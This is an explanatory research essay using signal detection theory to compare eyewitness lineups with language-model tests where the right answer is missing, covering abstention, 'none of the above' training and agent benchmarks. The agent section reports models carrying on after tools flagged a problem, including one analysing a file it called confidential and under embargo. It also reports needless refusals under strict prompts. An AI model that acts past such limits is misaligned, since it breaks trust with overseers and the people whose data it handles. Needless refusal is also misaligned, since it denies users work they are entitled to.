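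The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was listed and never declined to choose when it was not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 0.1% of the time, but this rose to 99% when the prompt added that the answer might not be among the options, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. In another test, Góral and colleagues removed the instruction to respond only with A or B, and the rate of declining rose from 9% to 84%. They also replaced the numbers with random nouns, so the options for a sum were words like "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently chose one of the nouns, which is hard to explain unless they were following the answer format.

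Góral and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful is partly to blame. They compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time and the further-trained version 16%. But DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% as a base model to 12% after training on instructions, then to 100% after training on human preferences, so further training can evidently damage this behaviour or restore it. A base model's high score is easy to overrate, because such a model is less likely to follow any instruction, including the one to answer only A or B. In one published sample, the base Qwen model correctly states that 122 is not listed, then invents further questions and answers them.

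In a human version of the test, 50 volunteers each answered 27 ordinary sums and three with no right option. The reported results are inconsistent. If 14 people caught none of the three trick questions and 15 missed exactly one, the average number caught could be at most 1.86, but the paper gives 2.02. The study suggests that some people will choose between two wrong answers, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

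Obedience explains much of a model's behavior when it has no way to abstain. It explains much less in Kim and Jung's experiment, where the model was told to abstain if no option was right and lost a point for a wrong pick, so choosing a wrong option meant disobeying. Wells's witnesses were also free to pick nobody, but most picked somebody. Another possible explanation is that models carry over a habit from questions that did have a right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, arguing that training has taught models to choose the best option but not to regard it as the only correct one.

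### Choosing the best option or accepting too many

Wang and colleagues kept only knowledge questions that a model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. They then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose that option on 60% of the MMLU questions and Llama 3 70B on 23%. When they replaced the right answer with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer", it did so about 60% of the time and otherwise picked an option.

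Wang and colleagues' most informative test suggests that something other than relative judgment is involved, although the phrase "least incorrect" implies comparison. They turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, so the model had nothing to compare it with. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options as true, and Llama 3 70B accepted 58%, even though the models reliably got the same questions right in multiple-choice form.

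Leniency alone would cause a model that judged each option separately to make many invalid picks. Suppose GPT-4o accepts 27% of wrong options and every question has three. The share of questions with at least one acceptable option could then range from 27%, if those options all fall in the same questions, to 81%, if no question has more than one. GPT-4o failed to choose "None of the above" on 40% of questions, which is within that range. For Llama 3 70B the range is 58% to 100%, and it failed on 77%. So an absolute rule can produce these failures, just as Clark and Gronlund found that it could produce Wells's removal data. This doesn't show that the models use such a rule, because they may lean towards "true" when given a single statement and behave differently with a list.

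In their arithmetic test, Góral and colleagues checked whether models chose the number nearer to the true sum, as they might if they were comparing the options to find the best one. Models chose the nearer number in about 53% of cases, barely more often than chance. However, most of these replies were to prompts that told the model to give only a letter, and a model that writes out its working may use the numbers differently.

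### Working backward from the list

Kim and Jung print two of GPT-5-mini's replies in which the model calculates the right answer and then picks a wrong one. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series. When the right answer is listed, the model calculates 1.58198 and picks 1.581. When that option is removed, it calculates the same value but picks 1.618, which it calls the closest choice.

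The other question is equivalent to asking how many people must be at a party to guarantee that three of them all know each other or that two are strangers. The answer is three. When that option is removed, GPT-5-mini still computes three, and its response points out that three is not among the choices. The response then brings up a better-known problem, which asks for three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers and has the answer six. Because six is on the list, the model infers that the questioner must have meant that problem. A human tutor might make the same guess about a misprinted worksheet, and it would be useful for the tutor to say so. But a program that reads only the final letter would record six as the answer to the original question.

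The model noticed in both replies that the correct answer was missing, whereas Wells remarked that it is hard to see that the culprit is not there. Two replies are too few to show how common this is, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, give broader evidence that models use the answer options in their reasoning. They tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, sometimes with the options and sometimes without. Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while they reasoned. The gain was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3-32B beat random guessing by 13 points on average when it saw only the options and not the questions,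 so the options alone contained some information about the correct answer.

One way a model can use a list of options is to work out an answer, find that it isn't there, and choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues examined cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, and found that this strategy accounted for only about 23% of them. The infinite series therefore illustrates what may be a minor strategy. Models could also try each option in the equation, rule some out, or infer from the options what kind of answer the question requires.

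All these methods work well on an ordinary test, because one of the options is right, but they lead to a wrong answer when the right one is missing. Raman and colleagues had reasoning models work on a question alone before seeing a list of options, in which "No other option is correct" sometimes replaced the right answer. Accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than when the models reasoned over an ordinary list. The experiment was mainly about how much models gain from seeing a list that contains the answer, so it supports this account of invalid picks only indirectly.

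Answer options can also make a model perform worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers stories in which the reader must keep track of what the characters believe about one another's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially when they had to answer without options. With options, they often gave up step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to justify one choice or another. The options helped a weaker model, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, which scored 55.7% with them and 51.0% without.

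### Computing an answer first

Models reject a list of wrong answers most reliably in mathematics, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* offers a plausible reason. A model can calculate the answer before considering the options, then find that none of them matches. In business ethics, it has to compare the options with one another, which is much harder when the right one is missing.

Kim and Jung's results without written reasoning fit this explanation. They asked six models to give only the answer, and three of them did far worse. The table shows those three and, for contrast, GPT-5-mini:

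| Model | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, answer only | Invalid picks, with reasoning | Invalid picks, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 97.3% | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 55.4% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

GPT-5-mini reasons internally before it replies, which probably explains why the change affected it so little. The other three models became much worse at solving the problems and also worse at rejecting a list without the solution. The invalid-pick rates here are for the restricted sets, but a model that answers without working through the problem may be consistently right because the same option always looks most plausible. It is therefore harder to separate ignorance from failure to reject in the answer-only figures than in the others.

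Calculation doesn't fully explain the contrast between subjects, part of which may come from how clearly wrong the wrong options are. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, accuracy on "global facts" fell by only 28%, not much more than in mathematics, although these questions mostly test memory for figures about the world. Like mathematics questions, they have exact answers, whereas a wrong option in business ethics may be partly true. Kim and Jung discarded 15% of their mixed-subject questions because of doubts about the answer key or the remaining options, compared with just under 10% in mathematics.

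A model can calculate the correct answer and still choose a wrong option. In a sample from Góral and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku correctly adds 59 and 63 to get 122, then immediately answers "B. 123". GPT-5-mini had also reached its own answers in both of Kim and Jung's examples. Calculating first gives a model good grounds for rejecting the listed options, but it must still compare its answer with them and report that none fits.

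No single explanation covers all of these results. The request to choose explains much of what Góral and colleagues saw, since the effect largely disappeared when they withdrew the request. But it can't explain why models instructed to abstain still made invalid picks. More likely explanations for those picks are a lenient criterion for choosing, mainly on knowledge questions, and attempts to make a listed answer fit, mainly in models that reason at length.

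### Results for newer models

Eltahir and colleagues tested the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. They deleted the right answers to two questions in each group of five reading questions and compared two formats, one of which listed "none of these" as an option. In that format, the model still chose a wrong answer on 10% of the altered questions, and it wrongly chose "none of these" on 18% of the unaltered ones. Ten other models, most of them smaller or older, chose a wrong answer on between 12% and 56% of the altered questions.

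In the other format, all the options for the group were in one list, and only the instructions mentioned that a question might have no answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave wrong answers to 17% of the altered reading questions, 38% of the altered graduate-level science questions, and 54% of the altered medical questions with images. Seven of the eight models with publicly available weights answered at least 87% of the altered reading questions. Eltahir and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so the same models may well do better with more reasoning.

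Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing a reply. Two of them, Jev and Liquid AI's d1, gave an answer to every list that contained no correct choice. Jev cannot answer outside its list, so its result reflects its design more than its judgment. The third, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse a question.

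Kim and Jung, Eltahir and colleagues, and Munot did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, so their figures don't show how either model would do at maximum reasoning effort.

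## Separating the ability to detect absence from the willingness to answer

GPT-5 abstained on 88.4% of the mathematics questions from which Kim and Jung had removed the answer. It may be good at noticing that an answer is missing, or it may just abstain readily. The same uncertainty applies to the 32% of Wells's witnesses who picked nobody when the culprit was absent. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations by comparing how often a person or model gives a response when a signal is present with how often they give the same response when it is absent.

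### Putting numbers on ability and caution

In this theory, each case produces some amount of evidence, such as how familiar a face seems. A person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds her criterion. Faces she has seen before usually seem more familiar than new ones, but familiarity varies within both groups. The two groups therefore form overlapping bell curves, and she will make some mistakes wherever she sets her criterion.

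Her hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases to which she says yes. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other cases to which she says yes. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
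- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The distance between the centres of the two bell curves is d′, pronounced "d prime". If d′ is zero, she can't tell the two kinds of case apart. The value c measures how reluctant she is to say yes, and it is negative when she says yes readily.

Gronlund and colleagues illustrate this with an invented exam in which students may leave questions blank. Students in both groups gain one point for each right answer, but a wrong answer loses one point in the first group and ten in the second. To maximise her score, a student in the first group should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure, while a student in the second should answer only when she is more than about 91% sure (ten chances in eleven).

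| Points lost per error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Hits ÷ false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 24 |

Students who risk ten points give far fewer right answers, but they know just as much. The whole difference is in the criterion.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) as the criterion varies. Both groups of students lie on the same curve. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the ROC curve follows the equation z(H) = d′ + z(F). Researchers can find several points on the curve by changing the payoffs, or by asking people how confident they are and treating each level of confidence as a separate criterion. The closer the curve runs to the top left corner, the more hits a person gets at the same false-alarm rate. The area under the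 curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses the two kinds of case.

### The ratio that rewarded caution

Eyewitness researchers long relied on a different measure, the diagnosticity ratio, which divides the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. A ratio of 1 means witnesses pick innocent suspects as often as guilty ones, so a pick is worthless as evidence. The ratio also rises when people become more cautious, so it can't by itself show which lineup procedure is best, as researchers assumed it could. In the exam, the ratio goes from about 6 to 24 although the students' knowledge stays the same.

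Gronlund and colleagues show the same effect with a theoretical model of witnesses whose discriminability is fixed:

| Criterion | Correct identifications | False identifications | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 63% | 15% | 4.2 |
| Middle | 50% | 6% | 8.3 |
| Strict | 37% | 2% | 18.5 |

The witnesses in the strict row differ from those in the lenient row only in being less willing to choose. A researcher who compared the two rows would wrongly conclude that the strict procedure was more than four times as good.

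The same numbers undermine a common defence of lineup reforms. Early studies suggested that the reforms reduced false identifications without reducing correct ones. When later studies found that correct identifications also fell, defenders of the reforms argued instead that false ones fell by a larger proportion. In the table, moving from the lenient to the strict criterion reduces correct identifications by 41% and false ones by 87%. Caution alone can therefore produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that witnesses have become better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

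The ratio contributed to the mistake, but so did the early results, which were unusually favourable even on d′, a measure that corrects for caution. Clark, Moreland and Gronlund compared the earliest studies of four reforms with all the studies published by 2011. The reforms concerned the similarity of fillers, how police choose them, the warning that the culprit may be absent, and showing faces one at a time. Their average advantage in d′ was 0.81 in the earliest studies and −0.02 across all the studies. Gronlund and colleagues conclude that three of the reforms make witnesses more cautious without improving discriminability, and that showing faces one at a time makes discriminability worse, a claim that other researchers dispute.

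A single value of d′ can also mislead, though by less. The formula gives 1.37, 1.55 and 1.72 for the three rows of the table, even though all three come from the same curve. The values differ because the formula assumes equally wide bell curves, whereas in this model memory for guilty suspects varies more than memory for innocent ones. As a result, d′ appears to rise by about a quarter, while the diagnosticity ratio rises more than fourfold. A tester can avoid the error by measuring several points on the curve.

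Lineups are also difficult to analyze because the theory was built for two responses, and witnesses have three: they can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup. Yang and colleagues explain that researchers usually plot only suspect picks. Critics object that this leaves out filler picks and rejections, so the curve may not show how well witnesses themselves tell guilty from innocent people. It may partly measure how useful a witness's response is to an investigator, who knows which faces are fillers.

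Another approach treats the culprit's absence as the signal and rejection of the lineup as the response, which is closer to what AI testers want to know. Wells's witnesses rejected the lineup 32% of the time when the culprit was absent and 21% of the time when he was present. These rates give a d′ of only 0.34, and the true value could be close to zero. As a group, the witnesses could barely detect that he was missing. The lineup without him also had one face fewer, so they had slightly fewer chances to pick someone.

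### Whether caution is worth its cost

In defense of the reforms, Steblay, Dysart and Wells argued that many of the correct identifications lost under a stricter procedure were lucky guesses, which pick the culprit one time in six in a fair six-person lineup. On this view, those identifications were never good evidence, and they came with additional false identifications. Gronlund and colleagues report this argument but dispute it.

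The claim about pure luck is doubtful, because McAdoo and Gronlund found that people who miss a face often still have some memory of it. But the extra identifications are weak evidence even if memory contributes to them. When the witnesses in the table relax their criterion from middle to lenient, they identify another 13% of guilty suspects and another 9% of innocent ones. If half of all suspects are guilty, only 59% of those extra identifications are correct.

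The other argument for caution is moral. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to apply his rule is to assign a penalty of 1 to each missed culprit and 10 to each false identification. The table below gives the average penalty per lineup for the same three criteria, under these penalties and under equal ones.

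| Suspects who are guilty | Cost of a false identification | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Half | 10 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Blackstone's rule favours the strict criterion if half the suspects are guilty, but the lenient one if nine tenths are, because there are then fewer innocent suspects to protect and more culprits to miss. Supporters of caution can therefore be right even if caution doesn't improve accuracy, but they need to say how much worse a false identification is than a missed culprit and how often police put innocent people in lineups, which nobody knows well. Gronlund and colleagues leave it to society and its policymakers to weigh the harms of each error, and they support warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent to protect the innocent.

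Gronlund and colleagues also point out that missed culprits can commit more crimes. They cite an Illinois investigation which found that the real perpetrators committed 14 murders, 11 sexual assaults and dozens of other felonies while innocent people were in prison for crimes the perpetrators had committed earlier. Those perpetrators were free after someone else had been convicted, so the figures are at least as much a reason to avoid false identifications as missed ones.

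### The missing half of an abstention test

In an AI test, a hit is an abstention on an item that lacks the correct answer, and a false alarm is an abstention on an item that contains it. The two sets of items must be matched and must offer the same option to abstain. Otherwise, the difference between the hit and false-alarm rates may come from the questions or the instructions.

Kim and Jung offered ABSTAIN only when the right answer was missing, so they measured correct abstentions but not needless ones. Gemini-3.0-Flash abstained on 90.1% of their answer-absent mathematics questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 79.3%, but these rates alone can't show whether Gemini was better at detecting a missing answer or just more willing to abstain. Suppose that, with ABSTAIN available, Gemini would also have abstained on 5% of answerable questions and Claude on 1.7%. Then both would have a d′ (the measure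 of detection ability) of 2.9, and Gemini would only be more cautious. If both had abstained on 5% of answerable questions, Claude's d′ would be 2.5, and Gemini would be better at detecting a missing answer.

Kim and Jung's three penalties for a wrong answer resemble the payoffs in the exam example. A model that maximised its expected score would answer when its chance of being right exceeded 11% with the smallest penalty, 20% with the middle one and 33% with the largest. Yet the rate of invalid picks for each of six models, on the questions it could reliably solve, varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points across the three penalties. The models may not have taken the penalties into account, or their confidence in most of their picks may have been too high for any of these penalties to make them abstain.

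Eltahir and colleagues recorded both kinds of error when they listed "none of these" as an option. On the reading questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked an invalid answer 10% of the time when the correct one was missing, and needlessly chose "none of these" 18% of the time when it was present. If it chose "none of these" on all the remaining altered questions, its sensitivity (d′) was about 2.2 and its bias (c) was about −0.2, a slight lean towards "none of these". That lean partly explains its low rate of invalid picks.

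### Training a model to choose "none of the above"

Further training can reduce invalid picks, but it may do so by making a model more willing to reject any list. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* describes training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on three versions of each question. One version was unchanged, one replaced the right answer with "none of the above", and one replaced a wrong answer with it. The model wrote eight responses to each version, and the researchers kept only questions that produced both right and wrong responses. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate a right response, while direct preference optimisation trained it to favour right responses over wrong ones.

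| Accuracy on MMLU | Comparison model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.632 | 0.625 | 0.636 |
| "None" is the right answer | 0.285 | 0.495 | 0.577 |
| "None" is a wrong option | 0.641 | 0.550 | 0.547 |

The comparison model had trained only on questions without a "none" option. Preference optimisation doubled its accuracy when "none" was right, but accuracy fell by more than nine points when "none" was wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* attributes the comparison model's better score in the bottom row to its tendency to avoid "none of the above". This effectively left it with three options instead of four and raised its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

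This looks at least partly like a change of criterion. The paper doesn't report how often each model wrongly chose "none", so readers can't calculate d′ from its results. But if the comparison model did so on 5% of the questions in the bottom row, its d′ would be about 1.1, and d′ would be the same after preference optimisation if the rate of wrong "none" answers rose to 19%. A 14-point rise is compatible with a nine-point fall in accuracy, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. A smaller rise would mean that discriminability had improved.

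The training had a similar effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were not in the training data. Preference optimisation raised accuracy from 0.182 to 0.389 when "none" was right and lowered it from 0.390 to 0.300 when "none" was wrong. A developer who looked only at the questions where "none" was right would overestimate what the model had learned.

### Agents that sometimes shouldn't act

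In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should do one task in each pair as asked, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a detail may be missing, two instructions may conflict, or a required tool may have failed.

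The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which an agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. Among 17 models available by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

Gemini and Claude reached those nearly equal scores in different ways. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should abstain, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude. Liu and colleagues calculated discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) with abstention as the response, so a positive c here means a lean towards acting. Gemini had a d′ of 2.06 and a c of 0.56, while Claude had a d′ of 1.73 and a c of 0.01. Gemini was probably better at telling the two kinds of task apart, although the margins of error overlap. It lost part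 of that advantage by acting too readily. Paired accuracy is higher when the criterion is balanced as well as when discriminability is high, so it can't replace separate measures of the two.

The separate numbers also show what changed within families of models:

| Models compared | d′ | c (positive means a lean towards acting) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.46 and 1.73 | 0.29 and 0.01 |
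| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.49 and 2.06 | 0.85 and 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 1.37 and 1.78 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.27 and 1.32 | 0.49 and 0.76 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro abstained correctly about nine points less often than V3.2 and acted correctly about five points more often. Its discriminability had hardly changed, but it had become more inclined to act, so a tester who measured only abstention would conclude that it had got worse, and one who measured only completed tasks would conclude that it had improved. GPT-5.5 had higher discriminability than GPT-5.4 and was also more inclined to act. Liu and colleagues describe all their comparisons as changes between generations, but they also compare Haiku with Opus, which are different sizes of Claude, and Flash with Pro, which are different tiers of Gemini. Those differences may reflect size as much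 as progress.

A model's criterion also depends on its instructions. Liu and colleagues added a strict paragraph telling agents to check every request and never to proceed if a check failed. Claude Opus 4.7 then abstained on 92.9% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79.0%, but its needless abstentions rose from 18.8% to 40.7%. Its d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, and its paired accuracy fell to 51.2%. The paragraph helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had acted too often, and raised its d′ from 1.49 to 1.90. Part of that gain may be specific to this test, because Liu and colleagues wrote the paragraph with the test's problem categories in mind.

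Even a low d′ doesn't prove that an agent failed to notice a problem. The measure describes how well an agent's decisions separate tasks with a problem from tasks without one, so an agent that noticed every problem and ignored them all would have a d′ of zero. In some tasks the problem appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped it. In one case GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis of it anyway. Testers therefore need to look at an agent's written reasoning and actions to find out whether it missed a problem or noticed it and carried on.

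### When a change of caution also changes the answer

In the exam, the penalty changes which questions students answer but not what they know. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each next word, has a similar effect. He expected a higher temperature to shift the criterion without changing discriminability.

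Cacioli ran three small open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. As evidence, he used the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which shows how probable the wording was under the model. He then measured how well this average separated right answers, which he treated as the signal, from wrong ones. His study did not concern missing answers.

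Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions, and made the criterion less lenient. It did not make the models more knowledgeable. The right and wrong answers of the base version of Llama 3 8B became easier to tell apart, but its accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

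The analogy with the exam fails because temperature can change the answer itself. A witness looks at the same lineup however cautious she is, but a model at a different temperature may write a different answer, and the tester then measures the evidence for that new answer. Changing the prompt did not isolate willingness to answer either. When Cacioli told two of the models to be cautious, they refused about 8% and 11% of the questions, but their discriminability also fell.

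His measure of evidence mixes how true an answer is with how natural its wording is. Models often assigned their own wrong answers about the same probability as the right ones, because they had worded the wrong ones in their usual style. When he substituted wrong answers drawn at random, the gap between right and wrong answers became much larger. His automatic scoring also marked about 30% of right answers as wrong in a sample checked by hand.

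His results are still a reason for care with d′. In every condition, the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, and when the variances differ in this way, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the criterion. If answer-absent items behave similarly, a small difference in d′ between a model that answers readily and one that often declines may not reflect a difference in ability. Testers could check by measuring each model under several payoffs or instructions and comparing whole curves, but they would need to confirm that these changes hadn't also altered the model's answers.

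### How far to trust a pick

Even perfect knowledge of d′ and c doesn't tell a user whether a particular pick is right. That also depends on how often the answer is present. Let p be the share of cases in which it is, R the rate of right picks in those cases, W the rate of wrong picks in those cases, and V the rate of picks when the answer is absent. Then:

Probability that a pick is right = pR ÷ [p(R + W) + (1 − p)V]

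In Wells's experiment R was 54%, W was 25% and V was 68%. Suppose 100 such witnesses each see a lineup, and the culprit is present for half of them. When he is present, 27 witnesses pick him and about 12 pick someone else. When he is absent, 34 pick an innocent person. About 73 witnesses therefore pick someone, and 27 of them (37%) are right. If the culprit is present in 90% of lineups, the share of picks that are right rises to 62%. That share can't exceed 68%, because some witnesses pick the wrong person even when the culprit is there.

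Police do better than this because they can discount filler picks. When a witness picks the suspect, police can multiply the odds of guilt before the lineup by the diagnosticity ratio to get the odds after the pick. If innocent suspects attract an average share of the wrong picks in Wells's experiment, the ratio is about 4, and a suspect with even odds of guilt becomes 80% likely to be guilty. If the innocent suspect is always someone like the man in photograph 2, whom 38% of witnesses picked, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability 59%. The ratio measures the strength of a pick as evidence, but researchers were wrong to use it to judge which procedure helped witnesses tell people apart.

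A user of a language model usually has no known fillers to discount, so the full formula applies. GPT-5-mini answered 94.0% of Kim and Jung's mixed-subject questions correctly when the right answer was listed, and made invalid picks on 46.5% when it was not. If half of a user's lists lacked the right answer, and the model never abstained on an answerable question, only about 64% of the model's picks would be right. If a tenth of the lists lacked it, about 89% would be right.

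### Blank lineups as control items

A blank lineup, which contains no suspect, gives police some information about V for an individual witness. If she picks anyone, police can treat her later identifications with suspicion. The students in Wells's staged-theft experiment who rejected the blank lineup later made fewer false identifications but about as many correct ones. If they had only been more cautious than the others, they should have made fewer correct identifications too. The blank lineup therefore seems to have selected students with better memories, not just more cautious ones.

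Developers can similarly mix control items, lists known to lack the right answer, into a model's ordinary work. Suppose a hospital uses a model to match patients' records to a list of diagnosis codes. Staff could take records that experts have already coded, delete the right code from some of the lists, and count how often the model still picks a code from those lists. The altered lists should contain plausible wrong codes, as real ones do, or the model may reject them more easily than it would a real list that lacks the right code.

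A model can answer any number of control items independently, so staff don't have to pass or fail it on a single response. An invalid-pick rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 control items and about two with 1,000. For a difficult case, staff could also first ask the same question with a list of codes known to be wrong for that patient. If the model picks one, they have reason not to rely on its answer to the real list, although a model that passes this check might still fail on it.

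The control items must also include lists that still contain the right code, with the same exit option. These show how often the model abstains needlessly, and they supply R and W for the formula. To predict how many of the model's picks will be right, staff would then only need to estimate how often real lists lack the right code.

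## Telling the test-taker that the answer may be absent

The criterion that a witness or a model uses depends partly on what the tester says beforehand. In 1967, officials in Clark County, Nevada, issued the earliest published lineup rules that Wells and colleagues found. The rules barred officers from saying anything that suggested the suspect was in the lineup. The form had seven numbered squares for marking anyone the witness had seen before, so a witness who recognised nobody presumably signed it blank. By 1998, Wells and colleagues wanted police to go further and warn every witness that the culprit might be absent.

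### A staged vandalism

For *Realism and Eyewitness Identification Research*, Malpass and Devine (1980) staged an act of vandalism in front of about 350 students at a biofeedback demonstration. Their accomplice tampered with the equipment, shouted an obscenity at the instructor, pushed an electronics panel to the floor and ran out. The students learned about 20 minutes later that he was an accomplice. Over the next three evenings, 100 of them each viewed a live five-person lineup through a one-way mirror. Every second student saw a lineup in which a different man stood in the vandal's place.

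Half the students heard an instruction implying that the vandal was in the lineup and that their job was to identify him. Their form had no option for rejecting the lineup, so anyone who wanted to reject it had to ask how. The other half heard that he might or might not be there and that they were free to say he wasn't. Gronlund and colleagues note that these students' form included an option for saying so.

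| The witness | Told he was there, no place to reject | Warned, with a place to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal present: picked him | 75% | 83% |
| Vandal present: picked someone else | 25% | 0% |
| Vandal present: picked nobody | 0% | 17% |
| Vandal absent: picked someone | 78% | 33% |
| Vandal absent: picked nobody | 22% | 67% |

Malpass and Devine concluded that the warning reduced wrong picks without reducing correct ones. The drop in wrong picks from 78% to 33% is too large to be chance. The evidence about correct picks is weaker, because with roughly 25 witnesses in each group, the difference between 75% and 83% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The warning could have prevented a fair number of correct picks without the experiment detecting it.

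A change of criterion would also produce much of this pattern. If absence is the signal and rejection is the response, d′ is about 1.3 in both columns, after the usual small correction for the zero. The warned witnesses rejected far more lineups of both kinds but were no better at telling which to reject.

The two groups also differed in both what they heard and what their form allowed. Some of the 78% may have thought that nobody matched, seen no way to record that, and picked a number instead of asking. The first instruction also implied that the vandal was there. An AI tester who compares an ordinary multiple-choice prompt with one that both mentions a missing answer and adds an option for reporting it likewise can't separate the effects of the two changes.

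### What the warning costs

Steblay (1997), in *Social Influence in Eyewitness Recall*, pooled the experiments on lineup instructions and concluded that the warning reduced false identifications without changing correct ones. Steven Clark reanalysed the same data in 2005 and found that correct identifications fell too. Mickes, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues (2017), in *ROCs in Eyewitness Identification*, describe both findings and point out that both rates would be expected to fall if the instructions changed witnesses' criterion for identifying someone.

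Steblay's later figures, from 2013, also show a cost. They cover 16 experiments with 3,200 participants and compare the standard "may or may not" warning with no warning. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives these averages:

| Witnesses who picked | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| the culprit, when present | 59% | 54% |
| a filler, when the culprit was present | 26% | 15% |
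| anyone, when the culprit was absent | 70% | 43% |
| a designated innocent suspect | 40% | 19% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the police suspect the right person. If half of all suspects are guilty, 100 lineups with the warning produce 2.5 fewer correct identifications and 10.5 fewer false ones than 100 without it. If 90% are guilty, the warning results in 4.5 fewer correct identifications and only 2.1 fewer false ones.

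It is less clear from the averages whether warned witnesses also discriminate better. Rejections rose from 30% to 57% when the culprit was absent, and from 15% to 31% when he was present. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose only from 0.51 to 0.67, while c, here the reluctance to reject, fell from 0.78 to 0.16. Calculated from picks of suspects alone, d′ rose more, from 0.48 to 0.98. But only experiments that designated an innocent suspect can supply the 40% and 19% rates of picking one, so this calculation may combine rates from different sets of experiments. The safest conclusion is that the warning makes witnesses a good deal more cautious, even when the culprit is present, and may also improve their discriminability somewhat.

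Mickes and colleagues varied the wording of lineup instructions but offered a "not present" option in every version. Their 5,223 participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop, played Tetris for five minutes and then saw a six-photograph lineup. One version of the instructions said that too many witnesses choose "not present" and asked participants to pick the most likely person even if they were unsure. Another only explained the options, a third added the standard warning, and the last told participants to choose "not present" unless they were "100% certain". Each version gives one point on an ROC curve. A further group received the standard warning and rated their confidence, which gives a second curve.

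The two curves were similar but not identical. This is roughly what we would expect if wording moves people along a curve without changing how well they can tell guilty from innocent suspects. Police who want more caution can either change the instructions or disregard low-confidence identifications, but the small difference between the curves means the two methods may not be exactly interchangeable.

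### Naming the possibility to a model

Kim and Jung also kept the form constant by letting the models answer ABSTAIN under each of three instructions. The first gave only the scoring rule, the second also told the model to abstain if it was unsure, and the third told it to abstain if no listed option was correct. The table shows how often each model made an invalid pick on the mathematics questions it had reliably solved when the correct answer was listed.

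| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
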